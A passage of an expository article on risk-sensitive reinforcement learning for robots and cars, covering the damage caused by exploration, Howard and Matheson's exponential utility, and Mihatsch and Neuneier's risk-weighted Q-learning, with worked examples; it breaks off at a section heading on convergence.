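# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for driving and robotics: limiting the harm of exploration

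## Why trial and error is dangerous for a physical machine

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Programs of this kind have learned to play backgammon and Go, and researchers also use the method to teach robots to walk and cars to steer. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes what the program maximises, so that bad results weigh more than good ones. The idea is older than most of the field. Ronald Howard and James Matheson worked out a version in 1972 that uses an exponential function to convert the total reward into a measure of its worth to the decision-maker. The approach appeals to people who build cars and robots because a program that learns by trial and error must try actions whose results it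 does not know, and when it controls a heavy, motorised machine, some of those trials can break things or hurt people.

### States, actions and rewards on a small robot

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot simple enough to show all the parts of the method. It weighs 1.2 kg, has four 3D-printed legs with two motors each, and walks back and forth inside a circle 60 cm across, with cables running to a wall socket and a computer. The learning program is the *agent*. At every step it receives 24 numbers: the angles and speeds of the eight joints, the rotation and acceleration of the body, and two numbers for the direction in which the robot should walk. Together these describe the *state*. The agent responds with an *action*, a target angle for each joint. An overhead camera then measures how far the body has moved in the intended direction. This distance is the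 *reward*, and it is negative when the robot moves backwards.

The sum of the rewards over a run is the *return*, written R. Most algorithms discount later rewards, so that

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ a little below 1 (0.998 for one of the two algorithms that ran on the Open Ant). A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning is the search for a policy with a high return. Because the same policy can do well on one run and badly on the next, the standard aim is the highest *expected* return, the average over all the ways a run might go. An agent with this aim is *risk-neutral*: it ignores how widely the returns spread around their average.

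The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. In this model, the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is only roughly true of real machines. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called Minitaur and found that delays in its hardware violated this condition badly enough to hurt learning. They corrected for this by adding the last five observations and actions to the state.

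### Why the agent has to explore

If the agent knew all the probabilities and rewards in advance, it could compute the best policy without acting. But it starts out knowing none of them and learns only about the actions it takes. An agent that always took the action that currently looks best would keep repeating the first behavior that earned any reward. In simulation, Haarnoja and colleagues saw that agents commonly got stuck diving forward, which covers some ground but ends in a fall. Their algorithm avoided getting stuck by keeping its actions varied for longer. Exploration, which means taking actions that don't currently look best in order to learn what they do, is therefore also how a robot learns that it can move without falling.

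The simplest way to explore is to pick a random action with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise pick the action that looks best. Even a small ε produces many random actions on a machine that decides often. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if it acts at random 1% of the time, it takes 360 random actions an hour. Rates on real hardware can be much higher. One of the algorithms run on the Open Ant chose an action every half second and acted at random with probability 0.255, or about 1,800 times an hour. The robot could withstand this partly because Lupu and colleagues had limited the agent to eight leg movements that they had prepared by hand.

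Steering and speed are continuous quantities, and there the common method is to add noise to the controls. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a 500 kg two-seat electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The policy set a steering angle and a target speed, and during training the software added to its output a noise term x that evolved by the rule

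xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

where εₜ is here a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, μ is the value around which the noise varies, θ sets how strongly the noise returns to μ, and σ sets the size of each new disturbance. In simulation they used θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4, so that each value kept 40% of the previous one's distance from μ. They adjusted the noise again for the real car. High-variance noise takes the car into more kinds of situation and teaches the agent more, while noise that returns quickly to its mean is easier for the human in the driving seat to anticipate. Kendall and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between the usefulness of the noise and the comfort of the safety driver.

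A third method is optimism about untried actions. The algorithm R-max treats an action as if it led to the best possible reward until it has tried the action often enough to correct the estimate. In a small game, this ensures that the agent overlooks nothing, but on a road, the untried actions include turning the wheel hard over at full speed. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, note that neither random choice nor optimism makes any attempt to avoid dangerous situations. They add that following one exploratory plan over a long stretch could do more harm than scattered random actions. In a car, one random steering command lasts a tenth of a second before the next decision can correct it, whereas fifty commands in the same direction steer the car off the road.

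### What goes wrong

Most of the useful behaviour robots learn involves contact, so a clumsy attempt can break the robot or whatever it touches. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) gives this risk as the main reason a person usually has to supervise. It also lists wear, repairs and the price of hardware among the reasons so much robot learning takes place in simulation.

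For walking robots, the most common accident is a fall. Haarnoja and colleagues warn that falls "will quickly damage the hardware" of a robot like Minitaur, a small machine of about 7 kg. Their robot learned to walk in roughly 400 attempts and 160,000 control steps, over about two hours. At 50 steps a second, it was moving for about 53 minutes of that time. A person had to set it up again whenever it fell or ran out of floor space. They named two critical problems still to solve, the dependence on these manual resets and the lack of a safety layer that would let the same method run on bigger robots.

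In a follow-up on the same kind of robot, *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) found that each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than the attempt before it. They had the robot alternate between learning to walk forwards and backwards, so that it stayed inside its training area, and they limited how far its body could tilt. On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no human help and the third needed two manual resets, compared with more than a hundred in the earlier work. On a soft mattress and on ribbed doormats, the number of manual resets rose to between 20 and 30, mostly because the training area was smaller. They compared numbers of falls in simulation, where falls do no damage. The tilt limit reduced the total during training from over 100 to about 40, which is still a lot for a machine that cannot withstand falls.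 A fixed penalty for tilting did slightly better, but only after tuning, which takes many complete training runs, each with its own falls.

Damage also builds up without an accident. Random commands are jerky, so Ha and colleagues filtered every command to spare the motors. For the same reason, Lupu and colleagues fitted the Open Ant with larger motors than it needed. They also cut the purely random steps at the start of one algorithm's training from 5,000 to 2,000, about four minutes, in part because random actions could damage the robot. Even so, during development the feet wore through, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked, and plastic gears wore down. The feet also ground dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction, so the robot was altering the conditions it was learning about. A leg broke during the experiments, but someone repaired it within ten minutes and training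 continued. Not all of this damage can be attributed to exploration, since ordinary walking also wears out feet and the broken leg was missing a screw.

Collisions are the other main category. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), several four-legged D'Kitty robots practised in the same space. They became more likely to run into each other as their skill grew, presumably because a robot that can hardly move does not get far enough to hit its neighbour. The researchers removed all but one robot about two-fifths of the way through training. Researchers can accept collisions if the machines are small enough. In *FastRLAP* (2023), Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues let a radio-controlled car hit things and recover while it practised. After earlier training on recorded data, the car learned to drive aggressively in less than 20 minutes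 of practice.

Collisions with a 500 kg car are unacceptable, so in the experiment by Kendall and colleagues a safety driver sat in the vehicle. The driver took control whenever the car left its lane beyond recovery, and drove it back to the middle for the next attempt. The software also had an "undo" function that deleted an attempt from the training record, and a common reason for using it was that other drivers wanted to use the road. Unlike a robot in a pen, the car could affect people who had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

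All of these cases involve broken parts, lost hours and human labour, rather than accidents on public roads. Laboratory papers are not enough to determine whether exploration has ever caused such an accident. An accident investigation would have to establish that the software was still learning at the time and that an exploratory command led to the crash.

Faster learning algorithms have reduced the time robots spend on trial and error. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot to walk on grass, mulch and a hiking trail in 20 minutes each, whereas Minitaur had needed two hours on a flat floor. Shorter training means fewer exploratory actions, but any one of them can still do as much damage.

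### During learning and afterwards

A robot can also do harm after it has finished learning. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls by a two-legged robot on concrete, unpaved roads and other ground. The robot was already using its control policy, and the falls did no damage apart from two failures from loose screws and glue. These falls reflect how good the policy was and how sturdy the machine was, whereas the falls that Ha and colleagues counted happened while a policy was still being learned. An algorithm can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, for example by crashing a hundred helicopters during training but producing a pilot that never crashes.

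Researchers have often scored only the end result of learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which ranked entrants by their performance after the learning phase. This is reasonable in a simulator, but with a real helicopter most of the expense comes during the learning phase.

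Safety during learning is also harder to achieve in principle. An agent with no outside information has to visit a dangerous state, or one much like it, before it can learn to stay away. *Leave no Trace* (2017) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which learns to abandon an attempt before it becomes unrecoverable but needs some early failures to learn where that point lies. García and Fernández conclude that no agent in a high-risk environment can avoid every bad situation without some outside knowledge. This limits any method that works through the reward alone, because the agent must crash, or come close, before the reward can reflect the crash.

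### Chance and ignorance

An agent may fail to foresee a crash because of either of two kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is chance in the world. For example, a tyre on a wet road sometimes grips and sometimes slides, and more data will not change that. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the agent's ignorance of how the world works, such as not knowing that a stretch of road is slippery. More data can reduce this ignorance, but someone has to collect that data on the physical machine.

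*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) classifies 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 using this distinction and defines three types of risk.

- *Domain risk* arises when the same action in the same state could have turned out better. It requires chance.
- *Policy risk* arises when the policy takes one action although another could have led to a better result.
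- *Exploration risk* covers results that are bad and that the agent has not yet explored well. In the formal definition, the agent's confidence in its knowledge of the action lies below one threshold and the value of the result lies below another.

Exploration risk is the only one of the three risks that learning can remove. A hole in the floor poses an exploration risk, but once the agent knows where the hole is, it can walk around it every time. If the floor near the hole is slippery, there is also a domain risk, and even an agent that knows the floor perfectly may slide in.

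Across the 72 papers they found 178 risk factors, of which 90 involved only ignorance and 88 involved chance as well. They did not count policy risk, because they held that every non-trivial problem has it. From the near-even split they conclude that safer exploration could mitigate roughly half of the risks an agent faces. That conclusion is too strong, because the count measures what researchers choose to study and is weak evidence of how often real machines fail for each reason. In 67 of the 178 cases the test problem was so abstract that no real harm could follow. Researchers also concentrated on harm to the agent itself, which was the main threat in 148 cases, while only 10 of the factors threatened other people, robots or agents.

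### Two families of remedies

García and Fernández sort the methods of what they call safe reinforcement learning into two families. One changes the criterion the agent maximises, and the other changes only how the agent explores.

An example from Matthias Heger's work shows how changing the criterion changes the choice of policy. Two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, leaving out a small term that both share. A risk-neutral agent picks the first, even though its worst possible return is 44 and the second yields 310 every time. An agent that maximises the worst-case return picks the second, giving up one point of average return to avoid the bad outcome. However, the worst case may be extremely unlikely, and an agent that plans only for it can become too cautious to be useful. Other criteria in this family are less conservative. Some, including the exponential utility of Howard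 and Matheson, weigh the average return against its spread or the probability of a failure. Others maximise the average return subject to a limit, such as the one on Minitaur's tilt.

Methods in the second family mostly use outside knowledge. A teacher can supply examples before learning starts, record demonstrations for the agent to derive a policy from, or give advice while the agent is acting. A smaller group uses a measure of risk to choose exploratory actions. Amodei and colleagues list six routes to safe exploration, which largely overlap with this classification. One is risk-sensitive criteria, and the other five govern how or where the agent explores: learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, staying inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, and asking a human first. Engineers can also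 hand-code protections, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues observe that this works as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

The families overlap, because changing the criterion also changes which actions look best and therefore where the agent goes. However, the controller that acts at random 1% of the time will still take 360 random actions an hour, whatever it is maximising. Once it has learned where the cliff is, a cautious criterion can keep it further away when it takes those actions, but the controller still chooses them without regard to risk.

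Any method that promises to limit the harm of exploration therefore has four questions to answer:

1. What does it transform or restrict: the return, the individual learning steps, or the actions open to the agent?
2. Does it deal with chance in the world, with the agent's ignorance, or with both?
3. Does the protection hold while the agent is still learning, or only once it has finished?
4. What has anyone shown on a physical machine? The answers run from nothing at all to a small car that learned to drive fast on real ground.

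## Howard and Matheson, 1972: putting risk into the objective

Ronald Howard and James Matheson came to the subject from decision analysis, the study of how people and companies should choose when results are uncertain. Their paper, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, appeared in *Management Science* in March 1972. Howard had already written a book about risk-neutral Markov decision processes. The 1972 paper keeps the states, actions and probabilities of those processes but changes what the decision-maker maximises. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, a collection they edited.

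### Utility and the certainty equivalent

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) begins with a choice between two lotteries. One pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, while the other pays 50 for certain. Both pay 50 on average, but most people take the certain 50.

Economists describe this preference with a *utility function* u, which assigns to each outcome x a number u(x) for its worth to the decision-maker. The decision-maker then prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. Average utility has no natural unit, so it helps to convert it back into the units of the outcome. The *certainty equivalent* C of an uncertain return R is the sure return with the same utility:

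u(C) = E[u(R)]

If u is the square root, for example, the first lottery has an average utility of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.58. A sure payment of 2.5 has the same utility, so this decision-maker would swap the lottery for any sure payment above 2.5.

Many functions would express some dislike of risk. Howard and Matheson narrowed the choice by assuming what they called the *delta property*: if every outcome of a lottery rises by the same amount Δ, its certainty equivalent also rises by Δ. A decision-maker with this property judges a new gamble the same way whether rich or poor. The square root does not have this property, because adding 100 to both outcomes of the first lottery raises its certainty equivalent from 2.5 to about 125 instead of 102.5.

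The delta property leaves only two kinds of utility function. Howard and Matheson cite Howard Raiffa's 1968 lectures for the proof, which is short if u is smooth. Adding Δ to every outcome moves all certainty equivalents by the same amount, so it cannot change the order in which the decision-maker ranks any two lotteries. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their scale and starting point. Therefore

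u(x + Δ) = a(Δ)u(x) + b(Δ)

for some numbers a and b that depend on Δ but not on x. Differentiating with respect to x gives

u′(x + Δ) = a(Δ)u′(x)

so the slope of u changes by the same factor over every interval of length Δ, wherever the interval starts. Only a slope proportional to exp(βx), for some constant β, behaves like this. If β is zero, the slope is constant and u is a straight line, which is the risk-neutral case. Otherwise u is exponential: exp(βx) for positive β and −exp(βx) for negative β, where the minus sign makes larger outcomes better. Solving for the certainty equivalent gives

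C = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

The decision-maker is risk-averse when β is negative and risk-seeking when β is positive. Howard and Matheson use the opposite sign, so their risk aversion coefficient is −β. Later writers call C, or its negative, the *entropic risk measure*.

### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A returns 10 every time. Route B is quicker and returns 12 on 95% of trips, but the other 5% end in a collision and return −20. Its mean return is 10.4, so a risk-neutral robot takes route B.

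At β = −0.01, route B has a certainty equivalent of 10.13 and is still the better choice. At β = −0.02, its certainty equivalent is 9.81, and the robot should switch to route A. The preferred route changes at about β = −0.0143. At β = −0.1, route B's certainty equivalent is only 4.22, and as β falls further, it approaches −20, the return from a collision.

For small β, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answers. Expanding the logarithm in powers of β yields

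C ≈ E[R] + (β/2)Var[R]

so a slightly risk-averse agent in effect subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance of route B is 48.64. The approximation puts its certainty equivalent at 10.16 for β = −0.01 and at 9.91 for β = −0.02, close to the exact values. At β = −0.1 it gives 7.97, nearly twice the exact 4.22. The error arises because the variance does not distinguish a rare large loss from a rare large gain. The next term in the expansion does, and for route B at β = −0.1 it takes off another 2.3.

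Because variance treats outcomes above and below the mean alike, the variance formula can also rank a better route below a worse one. Suppose a third route returns 10 on nine trips out of ten and 110 on the tenth. It never does worse than route A. But its mean is 20 and its variance is 900, so at β = −0.1 the formula gives it a value of −25 and ranks it below route A. Its exact certainty equivalent is 11.05. Exponential utility always rises with the outcome, so it cannot rank a route below another that never does better.

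### Working back from the last step

A robot makes many decisions in a run, and the utility depends on the sum of the rewards. Exponential utility makes this manageable because the exponential of a sum is a product.

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the system moves from state i to state j, and rᵢⱼ the reward for that move. Write Wᵢ(n) for the average of exp(βR) when the system is in state i with n steps left. The return from n + 1 steps is the next reward plus whatever the remaining n steps bring, so the factor exp(βrᵢⱼ) separates from the rest:

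Wᵢ(n + 1) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ exp(βrᵢⱼ) Wⱼ(n)

At the end of the run no reward remains, so Wᵢ(0) = 1. The computation works backwards from there, one step at a time, and the certainty equivalent in state i is (1/β) log Wᵢ(n). Each available action has its own probabilities and rewards. For negative β, the best action has the smallest sum, because dividing the logarithm by a negative number reverses the order.

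The ordinary risk-neutral recursion adds the next reward to the value of the next state, while this one multiplies that value by exp(βr). The work per step is almost the same. Past rewards also don't affect the choice. A robot that has just lost 20 on route B faces the same choice on its next trip as one that has not, because earlier rewards only add a constant to every possible total, and by the delta property this leaves the preferred option unchanged.

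### The long run

A machine that runs for thousands of steps has no obvious last step to work back from. For this case, Howard and Matheson put the products pᵢⱼ exp(βrᵢⱼ) into a matrix Q. Each extra step multiplies the list of W values by Q.

None of the entries of Q is negative. Provided that the system can get from every state to every other and is not locked into a fixed cycle, the theory of such matrices shows what repeated multiplication does. The proportions between the W values settle down, and from then on each step multiplies all of them by the same number λ, the largest eigenvalue of Q. The certainty equivalent therefore ends up growing by the same amount at every step,

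g = (1/β) log λ

which Howard and Matheson call the certain equivalent gain. It is the most that the decision-maker would pay for one more step, and it always lies between the smallest and the largest single reward. As β approaches 0, it becomes the ordinary average reward per step.

The settled proportions show how much better it is to start in one state than in another. Let vᵢ be this advantage for state i, measured against a reference state with v = 0. Then g and the v values satisfy

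exp(β(g + vᵢ)) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ exp(β(rᵢⱼ + vⱼ))

To find the best policy, Howard and Matheson adapted a method known as policy iteration:

1. Choose any policy, form its matrix Q, and solve for g and the v values.
2. In each state, compute (1/β) log Σⱼ pᵢⱼ exp(β(rᵢⱼ + vⱼ)) for every available action, using the v values just found, and switch to the action with the highest result.
3. If any action has changed, go back to the first step. If none has, stop.

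They proved that every round of changes raises the gain. There are only finitely many policies, so the procedure has to stop, and they proved that it can stop only at an optimal policy.

### A taxi driver in three towns

Howard and Matheson tested the method on an example from Howard's earlier book, in which a taxi driver works in three towns. In towns 1 and 3 the driver can cruise for passengers, go to a taxi stand or wait for a radio call. Town 2 has no radio, so the driver has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible policies. Each choice has its own probabilities for the next destination and its own payment for each trip.

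A risk-neutral driver should use the stand in every town, which earns an average of 13.34 a trip, compared with 9.2 for cruising everywhere. But at β = −1, cruising everywhere has the highest certainty equivalent of any policy, at 8.48 a trip, compared with 4.07 for the stand policy.

The stand policy loses so much because of one entry in the matrix Q. A driver at the stand in town 3 has a one-in-eight chance of a trip within the town, which pays only 2. The entry for that trip is (1/8)exp(−2), or 0.0169, and the largest eigenvalue of Q is 0.0170. The certainty equivalent therefore depends almost entirely on the possibility of repeating that trip over and over, even though the driver starts about 86% of trips in town 2, and trips from there pay 15 on average. Under the cruising policy, no repeating pattern of trips averages less than 8 per trip.

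The reverse happens for a driver who seeks risk. At β = 1 the best policy is to wait for a call in town 1 and use the stand in the other two. Its certainty equivalent is 15.87, almost exactly what the driver would assign to repeating for ever a good trip within town 2 that is worth 16 and has a probability of 7/8.

Between these extremes the best policy changes gradually. As β falls from 0, the driver should start cruising in town 1 at −0.1, in town 3 at −0.17 and in town 2 at about −0.25. Only five of the 18 policies are ever best for β between −1 and 1, and policy iteration found the best one in at most three rounds. Most of the change in the gain occurs between −0.4 and 0.4. The thresholds for cruising apply only to this set of payments. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the choice of policy as multiplying β by ten, so a β of −0.1 may make one robot cautious and leave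 another nearly risk-neutral.

### Steering against noise

The taxi moves between three states, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. In 1973 David Jacobson worked out exponential utility for linear systems with normally distributed noise and quadratic costs, a standard model in control engineering. One step of steering shows what he found. Let x be a car's distance from the middle of its lane and u the steering correction. A gust or a bump adds a random push w with mean zero and variance σ², so that the next distance is x + u + w. The reward is

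−u² − (x + u + w)²

which penalises both hard steering and being off-centre.

A risk-neutral controller chooses u = −x/2 and corrects half of the error, whatever the size of σ. The noise makes the average result worse, but it does so equally for every steering command. With exponential utility and negative β, the penalty on the expected distance (x + u)² increases by the factor

k = 1/(1 − 2|β|σ²)

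and the best correction becomes u = −kx/(1 + k). If |β|σ² is 1/4, then k = 2 and the controller corrects two-thirds of the error. So a risk-averse car steers back harder, and harder still on a windier road.

The formula fails when |β|σ² reaches 1/2. At that point exp(|β|w²) grows at least as fast as the normal distribution's probability of large pushes shrinks, so the average becomes infinite. Every steering command then has a certainty equivalent of minus infinity, and the criterion cannot rank them. Peter Whittle, who extended the theory in 1981 to controllers with noisy and incomplete observations, called this point "neurotic breakdown". It cannot happen to a taxi with a finite list of payments, because the taxi's gain cannot fall below the smallest payment. Quadratic penalties, which are common in robotics, set no lower limit on the reward, so a designer who keeps making a controller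 more cautious may find that no solution exists.

### An adversary who changes the odds

Jacobson also showed that his problem has the same solution as a game with no randomness, in which an opponent pushes the car. In the steering example, the opponent chooses the push w to throw the car off-centre but incurs a penalty of w²/(2|β|σ²). As |β| rises, the penalty for a given push shrinks. Breakdown occurs when a bigger push always adds more damage than penalty.

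The equivalence holds well beyond linear systems. As Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain, the certainty equivalent for negative β is also the result of a choice by an adversary who may replace the true probabilities P with others, Q:

C = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/|β|) D(Q‖P) }

Here D(Q‖P) is the *relative entropy*, the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero when the adversary does not change the odds and grows as Q moves away from P. The adversary minimizes the total, so the second term penalizes it for changing the odds.

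On route B, the robot's adversary does best by raising the probability of a collision from 5% to 6.8% when β = −0.01, to 9.1% when β = −0.02, and to 56% when β = −0.1. At 56%, the average return is −6.03, and adding the penalty for changing the probability gives 4.22, the certainty equivalent computed earlier. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) uses the long-run version, in which the adversary alters the transition probabilities in every state and incurs the same kind of penalty at every step.

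Howard and Matheson designed their exponential-utility criterion for randomness in the world, but this result shows that it also gives some protection against errors in the estimated probabilities. If an engineer's estimate of the collision rate is wrong, the average return under the true odds Q still cannot fall short of C by more than D(Q‖P)/|β|.

The guarantee helps when the model's probabilities are wrong, but not when the model rules out a dangerous event, because the penalty for giving such an event any probability is infinite. If the engineer has left a hole in the floor out of the model, the adversary can't add it, and no value of β will make the robot careful about it.

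### When the user's preferences are not exponential

Howard and Matheson defended the delta property as a useful approximation, while acknowledging that "few decision makers would accept the delta property in all circumstances." Sladky, in *Risk sensitive and mean variance optimality in Markov decision processes*, cites work by Kirkwood which found that a well-chosen exponential function usually approximates other utility functions very well.

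That may be true of moderate gains and losses, but exponential utility has odd consequences over a wide range of outcomes. An agent with β = −0.1 refuses an even chance of losing 7 or winning any amount, even a billion. The utility of a gain levels off, and half of exp(0.7) is more than 1, so no prize can make up for the loss. The same agent would accept an even chance of losing 1 or winning 2. In driving, outcomes range from a few seconds' delay to a death, and a single β that gives sensible trade-offs among delays may well give absurd ones among injuries.

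Ignoring past results can also be wrong for a machine. Suppose a laboratory can afford 500 euros of robot repairs a year. It might want the robot to move more carefully once the bills reach 450 euros, but under exponential utility the robot's behaviour cannot depend on the bills so far.

Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show how to handle any continuous, increasing utility function over a fixed number of steps. They add the total so far, y, to the description of the state. In terms of rewards, the value with no steps left is u(y), and the value with n steps left is

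Vₙ(x, y) = max over actions of E[Vₙ₋₁(x′, y + r)]

where x′ is the next state and r the reward. This is an ordinary risk-neutral problem on a larger set of states. The laboratory can now write down a utility that drops steeply beyond 500 euros, and the best policy will take the bills into account. The disadvantage is size. If the robot has 1,000 states and the program records the total at 200 levels, it has to compute 200,000 values instead of 1,000. For exponential utility, the factor exp(βy) comes out of the equation and the extra variable disappears, which brings back Howard and Matheson's recursion.

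Bäuerle and Rieder illustrate the choice of utility with a gambler who bets repeatedly. Suppose she wins each bet with probability 0.6 and a win pays as much as she staked. If her utility is the square root of her final capital, she should stake about 38% of what she has each time. With exponential utility and β = −0.01, she should stake about 20, whether she owns 50 or 5,000. Many people would find the first rule more reasonable for money. The choice is less clear for a robot, because its hundredth collision with a pedestrian matters as much as its first.

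Power and exponential utility also behave differently over the long run. For costs, Bäuerle and Rieder found that, under certain conditions, a risk-averse power utility leads to the same average cost per step as no risk aversion. Over thousands of steps, the spread of the total becomes small relative to the total, and the effect of risk aversion under power utility depends on that ratio. Exponential utility penalizes spread at each step, however large the total has become, so its effect persists.

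Discounting makes risk aversion fade over time, because shrinking later rewards has the same effect as shrinking β. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the best policy may therefore change over time even if the environment stays the same. With β = −0.02 and a discount factor of 0.998, the delivery robot should take the safe route for its first 168 trips and the risky one ever after. This switch is an artefact of the arithmetic, and an engineer who asked for caution is unlikely to want it. Zhang and colleagues compute policies that are as close to optimal as the user wishes and that change only during an initial period. This makes the calculation tractable, but it doesn't make the later risk-taking any more desirable.

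Other measures of risk avoid some of these difficulties. One is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Some later work on cars and walking robots uses it.

### A model known in advance

In all of these calculations, the probabilities and rewards are known before the first step. Policy iteration computes the taxi driver's policy from them, so the driver doesn't have to learn from experience that the stand in town 3 leads to bad trips. The agent never explores, so harm from exploration does not arise. Howard and Matheson report no physical experiment, and the application they mention is a model for buying and selling in a commodity market.

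The method could still help a robot whose engineers have a good model, because a policy computed with negative β will avoid risks that the model contains. But a robot that has to estimate the probabilities from its own trips may miss a risk. If it tries route B 20 times, there is a 36% chance that it has no collision and records a return of 12 every time. The certainty equivalent computed from those records is 12 for every value of β, so even an extremely risk-averse robot will prefer route B to route A.

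Mihatsch and Neuneier studied learning without a model in 2002, and research on it continues. Mirza and colleagues believe they are the first to give guarantees for learning Howard and Matheson's long-run criterion without a model from a finite amount of data. Their analysis concerns how accurate the estimates become.

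## Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002: from planning to learning

An agent that learns without a model sees one result at a time and has to revise its estimate of an action after each one. For a risk-neutral agent, the standard method is *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it computes the *temporal-difference error*

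δ = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is positive if things went better than the table predicted and negative if they went worse. It then corrects the entry by a small fraction α of the error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

The entry stops drifting once the errors average zero. The agent doesn't need to know the probabilities, because good and bad results already occur in the right proportions.

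Exponential utility does not fit this scheme, because the certainty equivalent (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] is the logarithm of an average. With a single result R, the formula becomes (1/β) log exp(βR), which is just R, so averaging these estimates gives the ordinary mean. The delivery robot's route B returns 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Its certainty equivalent at β = −0.1 is 4.22, but the average of single-trip estimates is 10.4 for every β. Averaging exp(βR) over pairs of trips before taking the logarithm lowers the average estimate only to 9.50.

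### Remembering the worst result

One way round the logarithm is to plan for the worst case. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called Q̂-learning, which looks for the policy whose worst possible discounted return is highest. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, a set of lecture slides, gives the update as

Q(s, a) ← min{Q(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}

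The entry stores the worst result so far, not an average. Because it can only fall, it has to start high. For route B, it drops to −20 at the first collision and stays there, whether collisions happen on one trip in twenty or one in a million.

Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch, who worked at Siemens in Munich, considered Heger's criterion too restrictive for most real applications. In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998), they point out that an investment manager who followed it would never invest, since prices can always fall.

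Worst-case planning can make an agent cause the accident it is meant to avoid. If a gust of wind could push a robot off a cliff at any step, the worst outcome of every route is a fall. If each step also carries a penalty, jumping off immediately has the best worst case. Gaskett observed this behaviour in a simulated cliff world in 2003.

### Weighing errors by their sign

Mihatsch and Neuneier's alternative, which they set out in full in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2002, leaves the return alone and transforms the temporal-difference errors. It has one parameter, κ, between −1 and 1. After each action the agent does the following:

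1. It computes the error δ exactly as in Q-learning.
2. It multiplies δ by 1 − κ if the error is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative.
3. It adds α times the result to Q(s, a).

With κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. A positive κ makes the agent risk-averse by giving disappointments more weight than pleasant surprises, and a negative κ makes it risk-seeking. This sign convention is the opposite of β's.

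The entry for route B settles at the value v where the weighted errors balance:

0.95(1 − κ)(12 − v) = 0.05(1 + κ)(v + 20)

Solving for v gives

v = (10.4 − 12.4κ)/(1 − 0.9κ)

The learned value is 10.4 at κ = 0, 7.64 at κ = 0.5 and −4 at κ = 0.9, and it approaches −20 as κ approaches 1. Route A always returns 10, so the robot prefers it when κ is above about 0.12.

The weights have the same effect as multiplying the odds of a collision by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.5 the odds triple, and the robot values route B as if 13.6% of trips ended in a collision. At κ = 0.9 it values the route as if half of them did. Exponential utility also effectively changes the odds, but by a factor that grows with the size of the loss, whereas Mihatsch and Neuneier's multiplier depends only on whether a result is worse than predicted.

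This matters when accidents differ greatly in severity. With κ = 0.166, route B has a value of 9.81, the same as under exponential utility with β = −0.02. If the collision penalty rises from 20 to 200, the exponential certainty equivalent drops to −62, while the κ rule gives −2.5. A κ that produces sensible caution about scratched paint therefore produces only slightly more than proportional caution about injuries. But κ is easier to transfer between robots, because multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the preferred policy.

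The effect of the κ rule also depends on how often the agent updates. A fair gamble that wins or loses an amount s has the value −κs. Suppose random gains and losses over one second have a standard deviation of 1. If the robot treats that second as one step, κ = 0.5 reduces its value by 0.5. If it divides the second into 100 independent steps, each has a standard deviation of 0.1 and reduces the value by 0.05, for a total of 5. Exponential utility with β = −1 deducts 0.43 for the single step and 0.50 for the 100 steps. An engineer who raises the control rate may therefore make the robot far more cautious without changing κ.

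### Convergence and rare accidents

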